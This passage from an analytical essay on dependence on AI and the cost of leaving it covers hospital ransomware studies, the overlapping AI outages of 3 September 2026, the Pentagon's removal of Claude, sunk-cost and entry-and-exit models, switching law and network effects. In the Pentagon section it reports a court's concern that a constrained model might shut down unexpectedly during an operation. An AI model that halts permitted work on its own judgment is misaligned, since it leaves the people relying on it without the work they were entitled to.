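Hospitals are a harder test because some patients cannot wait. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patient numbers fell by roughly a fifth in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The paper estimates that the attacks killed between 42 and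 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

Studying patients who were already in the hospital makes sense, because a hospital under attack turns ambulances away and the people it still admits may be sicker than usual. But the estimate is uncertain because there were few deaths, and an attack can disable scanners, laboratories and telephones as well as records. By contrast, Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied the WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service and found no increase in deaths at infected hospitals, though admissions fell by about 6%. That attack lasted only about a week, and their measure of mortality was fairly crude.

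Most hospitals keep paper forms for when electronic records fail, but having the forms does not mean staff can work on paper. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched patient safety reports and found 76 that described problems during such failures. In 46% of them, staff had no backup procedure or did not follow the one they had, and they carried one out successfully in only 28%. Staff file these reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures exaggerate how often the procedures fail. Nearly half of the reports involved laboratory tests, which depend on matching each sample and result to the right patient.

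A hospital can also fall back on neighbouring hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments that were not attacked but were close to a hospital group that was. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait went from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. If the attack had hit those departments too, patients would have had to travel further or go without care.

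| Case | How long users could wait | Share the fallback carried | Time to restore normal working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Hours | Nearly all, after the first few hours | More than two months |
| Norsk Hydro's pressing plants, 2019 | Days or weeks, depending on the order | About half at first, 70–80% after a week | Weeks or longer |
| US hospitals under ransomware attack | Minutes for emergencies, weeks for routine care | About four-fifths of usual patients in the first week | About three weeks for patient numbers |
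| Invented regional grid, year ten | Hours | Almost none | Hours if the AI can restart, four years if people must take over |

The Ukrainian companies fared best because they had kept breakers that a person could close by hand and crews who knew where the breakers were. They would have done far worse if they had automated more thoroughly and saved the crews' wages.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

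AI services had a small test of the same kind on the morning of 3 September 2026, when three of the main services failed at overlapping times. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in US Pacific time and come mainly from WIRED and from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

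| Service | Time of disruption | What was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 to 9:16 | Website, coding and office agents, and the connection that other companies' software uses |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 to 10:05 | Website, phone apps, the version on X, and connections for other software |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 to 8:17, with further errors before OpenAI declared the problem resolved at 9:55 | Chat and coding tools on several platforms |

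All three therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, though none failed for every user. ChatGPT users had difficulty logging in, uploading files, generating images and using voice mode, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*. Some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had to pair their phones with it again afterwards. The problems also affected products built on these models. Lyon (2026) reported in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* that the coding tool Cursor had problems with its Grok-based features.

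Google's Gemini may have been an alternative. Some users reported problems with it that morning, but Google did not confirm an outage and its status page showed none. Lyon quotes a user who joked that a Gemini model was the only one left for coding.

Nobody has established a common cause for the three failures. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the big cloud and network companies had reported no major incidents, so the overlap was either a coincidence or the result of a shared dependency that does not appear on public status pages.

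Two of the failures may well be connected. Anthropic competes with SpaceXAI but also rents computing power from it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent for one data centre at $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* (杨), a Chinese news report, relays an account from The Information that construction work accidentally affected a power line serving the Memphis site, with consequences for customers including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic has not confirmed this. Nothing published so far connects OpenAI's routing error to Memphis.

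The same report describes data centres that lacked a fallback from the start. The company built its first in 122 days and advertised that speed to investors. People familiar with the sites said the first two opened with a small fraction of the spare equipment that other large operators install, so a single broken device could bring down a whole cluster of computers. New managers are now adding backup power and cooling, and testing more before sites open, which will slow expansion.

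### Rival services as backups

A second supplier protects a customer only if the two rarely fail together. Suppose each of two AI services is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the failures are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from shared causes, those causes alone will take both down for about 4.4 hours a year, 20 times as long. Customers can seldom tell which figure applies, because suppliers don't publish everything they depend on.

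Services can also fail one after another without sharing any equipment. When ChatGPT went down in June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed the same morning, and TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded them. If so, the backups failed because too many people switched to them at once. The region would face this problem if several neighbouring grids planned to switch to the same backup supplier.

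In *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, Cornelißen (2026) advises software teams to have a backup that runs on different infrastructure, has already been tried, and can be switched to without changing the code. He recommends a smaller model on the team's own computers, which is good enough for most everyday work. Such a backup would have let a team keep working on 3 September, but the team would still have depended on AI.

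The outages seem to have had little lasting effect. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped, and that people had to write code and correct texts themselves again. An undated University of Iowa notice, apparently about the same outages, reported no direct impact on people at the university. Cornelißen thinks teams should plan for such events, but writes that three hours without AI are no great drama and don't justify rebuilding anything.

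Most people could simply wait out that morning's disruption at three leading suppliers, the kind of event Kim and colleagues had warned about. This is evidence against the more alarming accounts of present dependence, but the outage was short. A programmer can put off a task for three hours whether or not she still knows how to do it herself. A three-month outage would show which people could still work without the system.

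### What happens to output when access stops

Economists have used sudden losses of access to measure how much people rely on AI. The best-known case dates from the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the activity of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose.

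The quick recovery could mean that people easily went back to their old methods, or only that they had found a way to keep using ChatGPT. In a later analysis of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on which programmers are counted, so the drop by half is not a reliable measure of dependence.

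Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in US shares fell during short ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just been in the news. The drop shows that some investors were using ChatGPT, apparently to digest news, but those who waited for it to return had not necessarily lost the ability to read a company report themselves.

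All of these studies concern chatbots far weaker than the agents of 2026, and people had used them for a year or two at most. The studies are therefore a poor guide to what would happen now, when an agent may take on a whole day's work. A better experiment would need a longer loss of access that users could not work around. The US government's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 came closer, but most customers could still turn to other models.

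### Where AI already runs operations

Giving advice and running operations create different kinds of dependence. A dispatcher can make a decision without the system that advises her, but if a system that sends instructions directly to the plants stops working, somebody has to start sending them.

Power grids have automated much of dispatch without modern AI. Large US grid operators use conventional optimisation software to calculate new instructions for power plants about every five minutes, while people in a control room supervise. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, discussed AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024), mainly as an aid to human operators, for example in forecasting. AI has a larger role in battery storage, where Tesla's Autobidder software decides when large batteries should charge and discharge,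 and trades their power automatically. If it stopped, the batteries' owners would lose income and the grid would lose some flexibility, but other plants could normally make up the difference.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three-quarters of responding firms were already using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The firms also relied on a few suppliers, with the three most common accounting for 44% of the AI models that firms named and 73% of the cloud services. The survey came before agents were in wide use, so the share of autonomous uses may now be higher.

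Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and introduced an AI model, DeepFleet, to coordinate the robots' movements. People could not steer a fleet of that size by hand, but Amazon could fall back on older routing software. It expected DeepFleet to cut the robots' travel time by only about 10%, which gives an idea of how much it would lose by going back.

The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of which help a clinician to read a scan or a signal. A few give a result without a specialist's interpretation, such as IDx-DR, which the agency authorised in 2018 to check photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. A clinic that lost IDx-DR could send patients to an eye doctor, as other clinics do, but the patients would wait longer.

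Google's data centres show how an organisation can hand over control and keep the old method ready. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that adjusts the cooling equipment directly, where an earlier version had only made recommendations. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the equipment to the older rule-based controls. This fallback uses more energy, but it can handle all the cooling and takes over almost at once. It also costs little to keep because it runs in software and doesn't rely on staff who must be paid and eventually replaced.

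Security agencies also want industrial operators to keep the capacity to work manually. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to make sure that critical work can continue if AI fails, and not to let language models make safety decisions. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. This is guidance, so an operator that finds manual capacity too expensive can usually decline to follow it.

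None of these examples depends on AI nearly as much as the invented grid does. Losing the AI would not stop an essential service for years in any of them, and in most, people or older software could take over within hours or days. Most are at about the stage the region had reached in its first year or two, when the new system was running and the old method still worked. The warehouses and some software teams are further along because they have begun to take on more work than they could do by hand. They could still scale back, as Southwest did when it flew a third of its flights, if their customers could tolerate a similar reduction in service.

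## Sunk investment and the cost of switching

Even with a trained crew and working consoles, the region would need double staffing during the changeover, new safety tests, and some tolerance for mistakes in the first few months if it went back. Officials who want to keep the AI dispatcher may also point to what the region has already spent on it and to the people whose jobs depend on it. People call all of this the cost of leaving, but only some of it is a good reason to keep the system.

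### Which costs should count

Suppose the region has spent 100 on the AI dispatcher and expects 40 in net benefits from it over the next ten years. A different arrangement would bring 60 before the cost of switching. The region should stay if switching costs 30, because 60 − 30 is less than 40, but it should leave if switching costs only 10. This switching cost covers retraining, approvals, rebuilding software, lost output and relearning any skills that have faded.

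The 100 doesn't count in either sum, because the region can't get it back whatever it decides. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and staying with a project because of it the sunk cost fallacy.

The 100 already spent also gave people a stake in the system. Lenders expect repayment from its fees, technicians maintain it, and the supplier has hired staff to serve the region. Leaving would cause them future losses, so they are not committing the sunk cost fallacy when they oppose it. But the region should not count all of those losses as its own. If the supplier loses 5 in fees, the region saves 5. If a technician spends a year out of work, the region does bear a real loss, which should be included in the switching cost. People with a stake can also use political influence to keep a system going after switching has become worthwhile.

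### Experiments on sunk costs

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published the classic experiments in 1985. In one, they asked people to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a Wisconsin trip they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to fall on the same weekend, and neither ticket was refundable. Just over half chose Michigan, the trip they expected to enjoy less.

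In another experiment, people imagined running an airline and deciding whether to fund an aircraft invisible to radar after a rival had brought out a better one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 85% of people would pay to finish it. When the project had not started, only 17% would spend the company's last million dollars on it. Sunk costs may not explain the whole gap, since in the first version a modest sum bought a finished aircraft.

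Arkes and Blumer also tested real behaviour by randomly assigning the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theatre to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, while both discount groups averaged 3.3. In the second half, the difference was no longer significant.

Later evidence is mixed. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) gave more than 6,000 people in 36 samples a related scenario about whether to go to a football game in freezing weather. People who imagined having paid for the ticket were slightly keener to go than those who imagined getting it free. In a field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) varied what households paid for a water disinfectant and found no consistent evidence that paying more made them use it more.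 The fallacy is real, but it seems too weak and inconsistent to explain every disappointing system that an organisation keeps.

### Dixit's model of entry and exit

Avinash Dixit's 1989 model gives a reason for staying that doesn't depend on a mistake. A firm can pay a one-off cost k to enter a market. It then pays a running cost w each year and sells its output at a price P, which drifts randomly. It can leave at any time by paying an exit cost l, but would have to pay k again to return.

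If the price never changed, the firm would enter if P covered the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and leave if P was below the running cost minus interest on the exit cost. When the price fluctuates, entering also means giving up the chance to wait and see how the price moves, and leaving means the firm would have to pay k again to profit from a recovery. The firm therefore waits for a higher price before entering, and a lower one before leaving, than it would if the price never changed.

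With no overall trend in the price, the value of being in the market minus the value of being out of it is

G(P) = (P − w)/ρ + B × P⁻ᵃ − A × Pᵇ

Here ρ is the interest rate. The first term is the value of operating forever at today's expected price, the second is the value of being able to leave, and the third is the value of being able to enter later, which a firm gives up when it enters now. The exponents b and −a are the two values of x that solve ½σ²x(x − 1) = ρ, where σ measures how much the price fluctuates in a year. Four conditions then fix A, B and the two thresholds: G equals k at the entry price and −l at the exit price, and the slope of G is zero at both prices. The zero slopes mean the firm could not gain by acting slightly earlier or later.

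In Dixit's base case, the running cost is 1 a year, the entry cost is 4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5% and price volatility (σ) is 10%. The full cost, which adds interest on the entry cost to the running cost, is then 1.1 a year. The firm enters only when the price reaches 1.467, a third above full cost, and leaves only when it falls to 0.766, 23% below running cost. Solving the same equations for other values of σ shows that the gap between the entry and exit prices widens as σ rises.

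| Yearly fluctuation in price (σ) | Firm enters at | Firm leaves at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.100 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 1.302 | 0.850 |
| 10% (base case) | 1.467 | 0.766 |
| 20% | 1.783 | 0.655 |

Between the two thresholds, a firm neither enters nor exits. This is the same hysteresis as in Lambiotte's model of AI adoption, but here it occurs without any loss of skill. Even tiny entry costs produce it. If k were 0.04 instead of 4, the thresholds would still be roughly 7% above and below the running cost.

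The result depends on the kind of investment. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, studied research projects whose outcome is itself uncertain, and found that a firm can do best by abandoning them quickly as profitability falls, sometimes while expected profit is still positive.

### Keeping an AI system that has disappointed

Suppose the region's AI dispatcher costs 1 a year to run and its benefits have fallen to 0.85. Using the numbers in Dixit's base case, the region should keep it for now, because the benefits may recover and returning to it later would cost 4. The region should keep the dispatcher as long as its benefits stay above 0.766, even though it wouldn't be worth buying today unless they were above 1.467. Managers often ask whether they would buy a system today if they didn't already have it, and that test could lead them to drop one they should keep.

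If leaving also costs 4, the exit threshold drops to about 0.65. An official who keeps the system at 0.70 might therefore be weighing the costs correctly, or might be unable to admit that the purchase was a mistake. One way to find out is to ask the official how bad the results would have to get before the region left, and what news might change the outlook. Someone following Dixit's reasoning could answer both questions without mentioning the system's original price.

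The argument for waiting weakens when there is little left to learn. If engineers establish that a permanent flaw caused the disappointing results, there is no recovery to wait for. In Dixit's model, the exit cost also stays the same however long the firm waits, but the region's rises as its dispatchers retire. If the region waits for the system to improve, the system could remain poor while leaving becomes unaffordable. This risk is a reason to leave earlier than the formula implies, or to pay to keep the exit cost down while waiting.

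### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The US Defense Department's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2026 is the most fully reported case of a customer leaving an AI supplier. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first model of its kind that the department approved for classified networks. Staff used it to analyse information and write software. It also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

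The department became worried about its dependence in January 2026, after a US raid captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, saw a risk that the supplier might cut off access. Michael recalled that the leadership then realised it had no alternative provider (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

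Negotiations over the contract broke down the following month. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The region's contract had the same notice period.

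The six-month ramp-down would have ended on 27 August, but the deadline moved twice. A memo of 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, allowed 180 days, until 2 September. An almost identical memo of 2 April, which Breaking Defense (2026) obtained, restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. CBS News reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. It also covered contractors' work for the department. Davies could grant exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

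#### What made it slow

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping models was simple. The hard part was everything people had built around Claude, and each replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving the tools then in use in operations in Iran.

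According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, parts of the department's Maven system relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software. The report said developers would also lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

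Many users didn't want to give up Claude, which they considered better than its rivals. IT staff resented the order because they had only recently got operators comfortable with AI. Some people in the department were "slow-rolling" the change while still building new workflows with Claude, which would add to the eventual cost of switching. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle.

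Delay of this kind can be sensible by Dixit's reasoning, because an agency that leaves at once risks paying for the move twice if the order is reversed. Contractors faced the same choice, and some considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. They had some reason to expect a reversal. A federal judge permanently blocked the supply-chain designation in late August (Prior, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*, 2026). But the department had used two different laws, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld its position by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority cited the risk that an overly constrained model would shut down unexpectedly during a military operation.

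Users had also learned which of Claude's answers to distrust. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about people trusting a new model too much in the early stages. They would be watching for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, a risk that the financial cost of switching would not include.

#### When the removal was complete

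On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him calling it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude altogether, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic*. The exit had taken just over seven months. A Korean account of the BBC's report, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay beyond August to Claude's presence in several systems.

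Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael said in September that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". The Marine Corps had announced in March that it would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the department as still testing replacements across its classified systems on 8 June. Nobody has published a date, but these reports can all be true if the armed services moved at different times and the last Maven users switched around midsummer.

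Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact. He said the successors were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In the spring, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

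Neither man is a neutral witness, because Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar credits customers' ability to switch between models for Palantir's commercial growth. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir still works with Anthropic. The department has not published what the change cost or how much work it lost in the process.

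Still, the exit took well under Saunders's 12 to 18 months. He may have meant replacing a whole system, while much of the Pentagon's work involved changing the model inside a system that stayed. The department also had advantages that few customers have. It could order everyone to move, several rival companies wanted the business, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Anthropic was to keep providing its services during the phase-out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reported, so the department never had to manage without any model.

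### Two models withdrawn overnight

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

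The models had been out for only a few days, so most customers had little time to build anything on them. They could return to the model they had used the week before, for which they already had prompts and software. The British MP Tom Tugendhat still complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). But customers had no workflows as elaborate as Maven's to rebuild.

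The two cases differ in more than timing. The Pentagon ordered its own staff to give something up, while in June the supplier withdrew the product and left users no way to delay. Anyone with the power to shut down a service can do it within hours. The harm depends on what users have built on the service by then, and even a few months of building can make a large difference. Capital Brief reported in the first days after the Pentagon's order that defence technology companies were already dropping Claude, while the military kept using it through Maven in the campaign in Iran.

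### Changing supplier is not the same as going back

Both were supplier exits, in which one provider's AI system replaced another's. Neither tested full withdrawal, in which people go back to doing the work without AI. The Pentagon's users moved to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and most users of Fable 5 could switch to another Claude model or a competitor's.

The closest case to full withdrawal appeared in the Reuters report, in which an official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. They could do this because they still had the software and knew how to use it, but the official described the change as wasteful. Nobody reported how long the work took or how many people did it.

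Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that is 4,000 hours of work against four. If the military returned fully to the old method, by his figures it would need roughly ten teams of 50, or 500 trained planners, to produce such a plan every working day. Sankar sells the software, and his figures don't separate the contribution of the AI models from that of the rest of Maven. But even if the true ratio were 50 to one, the department could not return to the old method at the current pace without hiring and training many more planners.

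Switching AI suppliers smoothly could make it harder to stop using AI altogether. Each successful switch keeps the work automated for longer, while the people who did it by hand move on. Officials who have just replaced one AI system without trouble may also conclude that they are not dependent. They would be right that they do not depend on Anthropic, but replacing one system with another does not test whether they could manage without AI.

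### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Replacing hardware costs more than replacing a model, and early estimates can fall far short, as they did in the US programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small telephone and internet carriers, many of them rural, had bought the equipment because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress, citing national security, passed a law to reimburse carriers for removing it. That year, carriers told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that replacement would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress later provided $1.9 billion.

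When the FCC assessed the detailed applications in 2022, it found $4.98 billion in reasonable costs. The increase came partly from Congress's decision to let larger carriers apply. The FCC had only enough money to pay about 40% of each carrier's approved costs. Carriers had a year to finish after receiving their first payment, but many needed extensions, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after the original law.

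For those four years, the exit was legal, the government wanted it and other manufacturers sold suitable equipment. It was delayed mainly by a lack of money, and also by the work of visiting remote towers and replacing equipment without cutting off customers. A plan that promises the region it can always replace its AI-controlled hardware should therefore specify who would pay and where the money would come from. This too was a supplier exit, since the carriers installed another company's radios and kept operating as before.

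### What the EU Data Act changes

Suppliers create some switching costs themselves. A cloud company might charge customers to take their own data away, require a long notice period, or store the data in a format that no competitor can read. The law can address all three practices. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch.

A cloud provider may require no more than two months' notice, and must normally complete the transfer within 30 days after that. If it is technically impossible to meet that deadline, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. It must help with the move, keep the service running during the transfer, and give the customer at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve data. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results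 from the new service. Other cloud providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common machine-readable format.

Throughout 2026, suppliers may still charge for switching, but only what it costs them. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge at all. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules for some older contracts, mainly those for custom-made services or with smaller providers, while keeping the ban on switching charges.

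A cloud-based AI service will often fall under these rules, depending on how the supplier provides it. The customer could then take away its prompts, records and uploaded documents, but the supplier would not have to hand over the model itself because the Act protects trade secrets. Prompts written for one model may also work poorly with another, and the Act doesn't cover the cost of rewriting them, repeating safety approvals or retraining staff. These tasks made up much of the Pentagon's difficulty.

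The Act would make it cheaper for the region to hire a second AI supplier, or to threaten to do so when the first raises its prices. By Dixit's reasoning, lower switching costs should also make customers more willing to try a system, since a mistake would cost less to correct. The Act doesn't require anyone to keep a human crew, and a region that can change AI suppliers in three months may see even less reason to pay for a crew.

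## Network effects and the difficulty of leaving alone

A region that could cover its own switching costs would still depend on its neighbours. If it went back to slower, hand-made schedules, it would lose much of its power trade with them, however good its crew. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product or practice is worth more to each user the more others use it. *Path Dependence*, an article in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one. Network effects influence which technology people end up with, and can keep them using it after most would like to stop.

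### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard model comes from Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which a journal published in 1989. In the model, people choose one after another between two new technologies, in an order that no observer can predict. Arthur assumes increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter. This could happen because engineers learn from experience, or because users of the same technology can work together.

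Suppose that many regions are replacing worn-out control rooms, and each must choose between two AI dispatch systems, A and B. Half the regions rely on wind power and naturally prefer A. The other half rely on gas and prefer B. If a regions already use A and b regions already use B, the next region receives the following benefits:

| Next region to choose | From system A | From system B |
|---|---|---|
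| Wind region | 10 + 2a | 5 + 2b |
| Gas region | 5 + 2a | 10 + 2b |

If no region has chosen yet, a wind region takes A, which is worth 10 to it, over B, which is worth 5. But if one region already uses A and four use B, A is worth 12 to a wind region and B is worth 13, so it takes B. A region chooses against its natural favourite when the other system's lead exceeds the strength of the region's preference (5) divided by the benefit of each extra user (2), which is 2.5. Once either system is three regions ahead, every later region chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

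Until then, the lead depends on which kind of region happens to choose next, and each kind is equally likely. Each system starts with an even chance of winning, and it takes nine choices on average to decide the winner. If the first region to choose is a wind region, A's chance of winning rises to two-thirds. If the second is too, it rises to five-sixths. Which system wins the whole market can therefore depend on which region's control room wore out first.

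Stronger preferences for a system improve its odds but don't guarantee that it wins. If gas regions valued B 11 more than A, instead of 5 more, A would need a lead of six before they chose it, while B would still need a lead of only three before wind regions chose it. A would win one time in three.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all regions are alike, and that each gets 10 + a from adopting A or 5 + 2b from adopting B, where a and b are the numbers of earlier adoptions of each. The first region chooses A, and so does every region after it. After 20 adoptions, the next region gets 30 from A and would get only 5 from B. If the first 20 had chosen B, it would have got 45 from B. A subsidy for B would now need to exceed 25 to make that region choose it, and the subsidy needed grows with every further adoption of A.

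These results depend on the model's assumptions. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of wider use level off. He also assumes that nobody owns either technology. A company that owned B could pay the first few regions to adopt it and recover the money later, which is one reason to doubt that much better technologies often lose. The model also doesn't include leaving, because each adopter keeps its choice permanently.

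### Why nobody leaves first

Suppose ten regions share an AI dispatch system and all come to believe they would be better off without it. Each may leave whenever it likes. The table gives one region's payoff in two versions. In the first, a region mainly needs to match its neighbours. In the second, a region that keeps the system while the others give it up also gains an advantage over them, for example by undercutting their electricity prices.

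| This region | The other nine | Payoff if matching matters most | Payoff if staying gives an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stay | 4 | 4 |
| Leaves | Stay | 1 | 1 |
| Stays | Leave | 3 | 8 |
| Leaves | Leave | 6 | 6 |

In both versions, leaving together gives everyone 6 instead of 4, but a region that leaves alone drops to 1. The regions can stay stuck even if each one understands the whole table. In Lambiotte's model of skill loss, by contrast, people copied colleagues who were earning more.

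The two versions need different remedies. If matching matters most, a region that expects the others to leave will want to leave too, since it gets 6 by leaving and only 3 by staying. Agreeing on a date may be enough if everyone believes in the agreement. If staying gives an advantage, a region does better by staying whatever the others do, so an agreement to leave would fail without enforcement. A fine of more than 2 would stop a region from breaking an agreement that all the others kept, but making a region leave even if it expected the others to stay would require a fine of more than 3.

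In the first version, the regions also don't all have to leave at once. If the payoffs change evenly as more regions leave, leaving becomes worthwhile for a region once five of the other nine have left. Six regions could therefore leave together and expect the remaining four to follow.

### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that measured a trap of this kind on social media among more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked students to value a shutdown that covered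 every participant, including themselves. Students could demand money to accept the shutdown or give up money to make it happen.

The choices had real stakes. For the first question, for example, the researchers would later draw a random price and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated risked missing a payment they would have accepted.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
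|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues measure the harm of being left out while others carry on as the gap between how students value quitting alone and how they value a general shutdown. The gap is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which people can ignore without missing anything social, students put a positive value on the apps' existence, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

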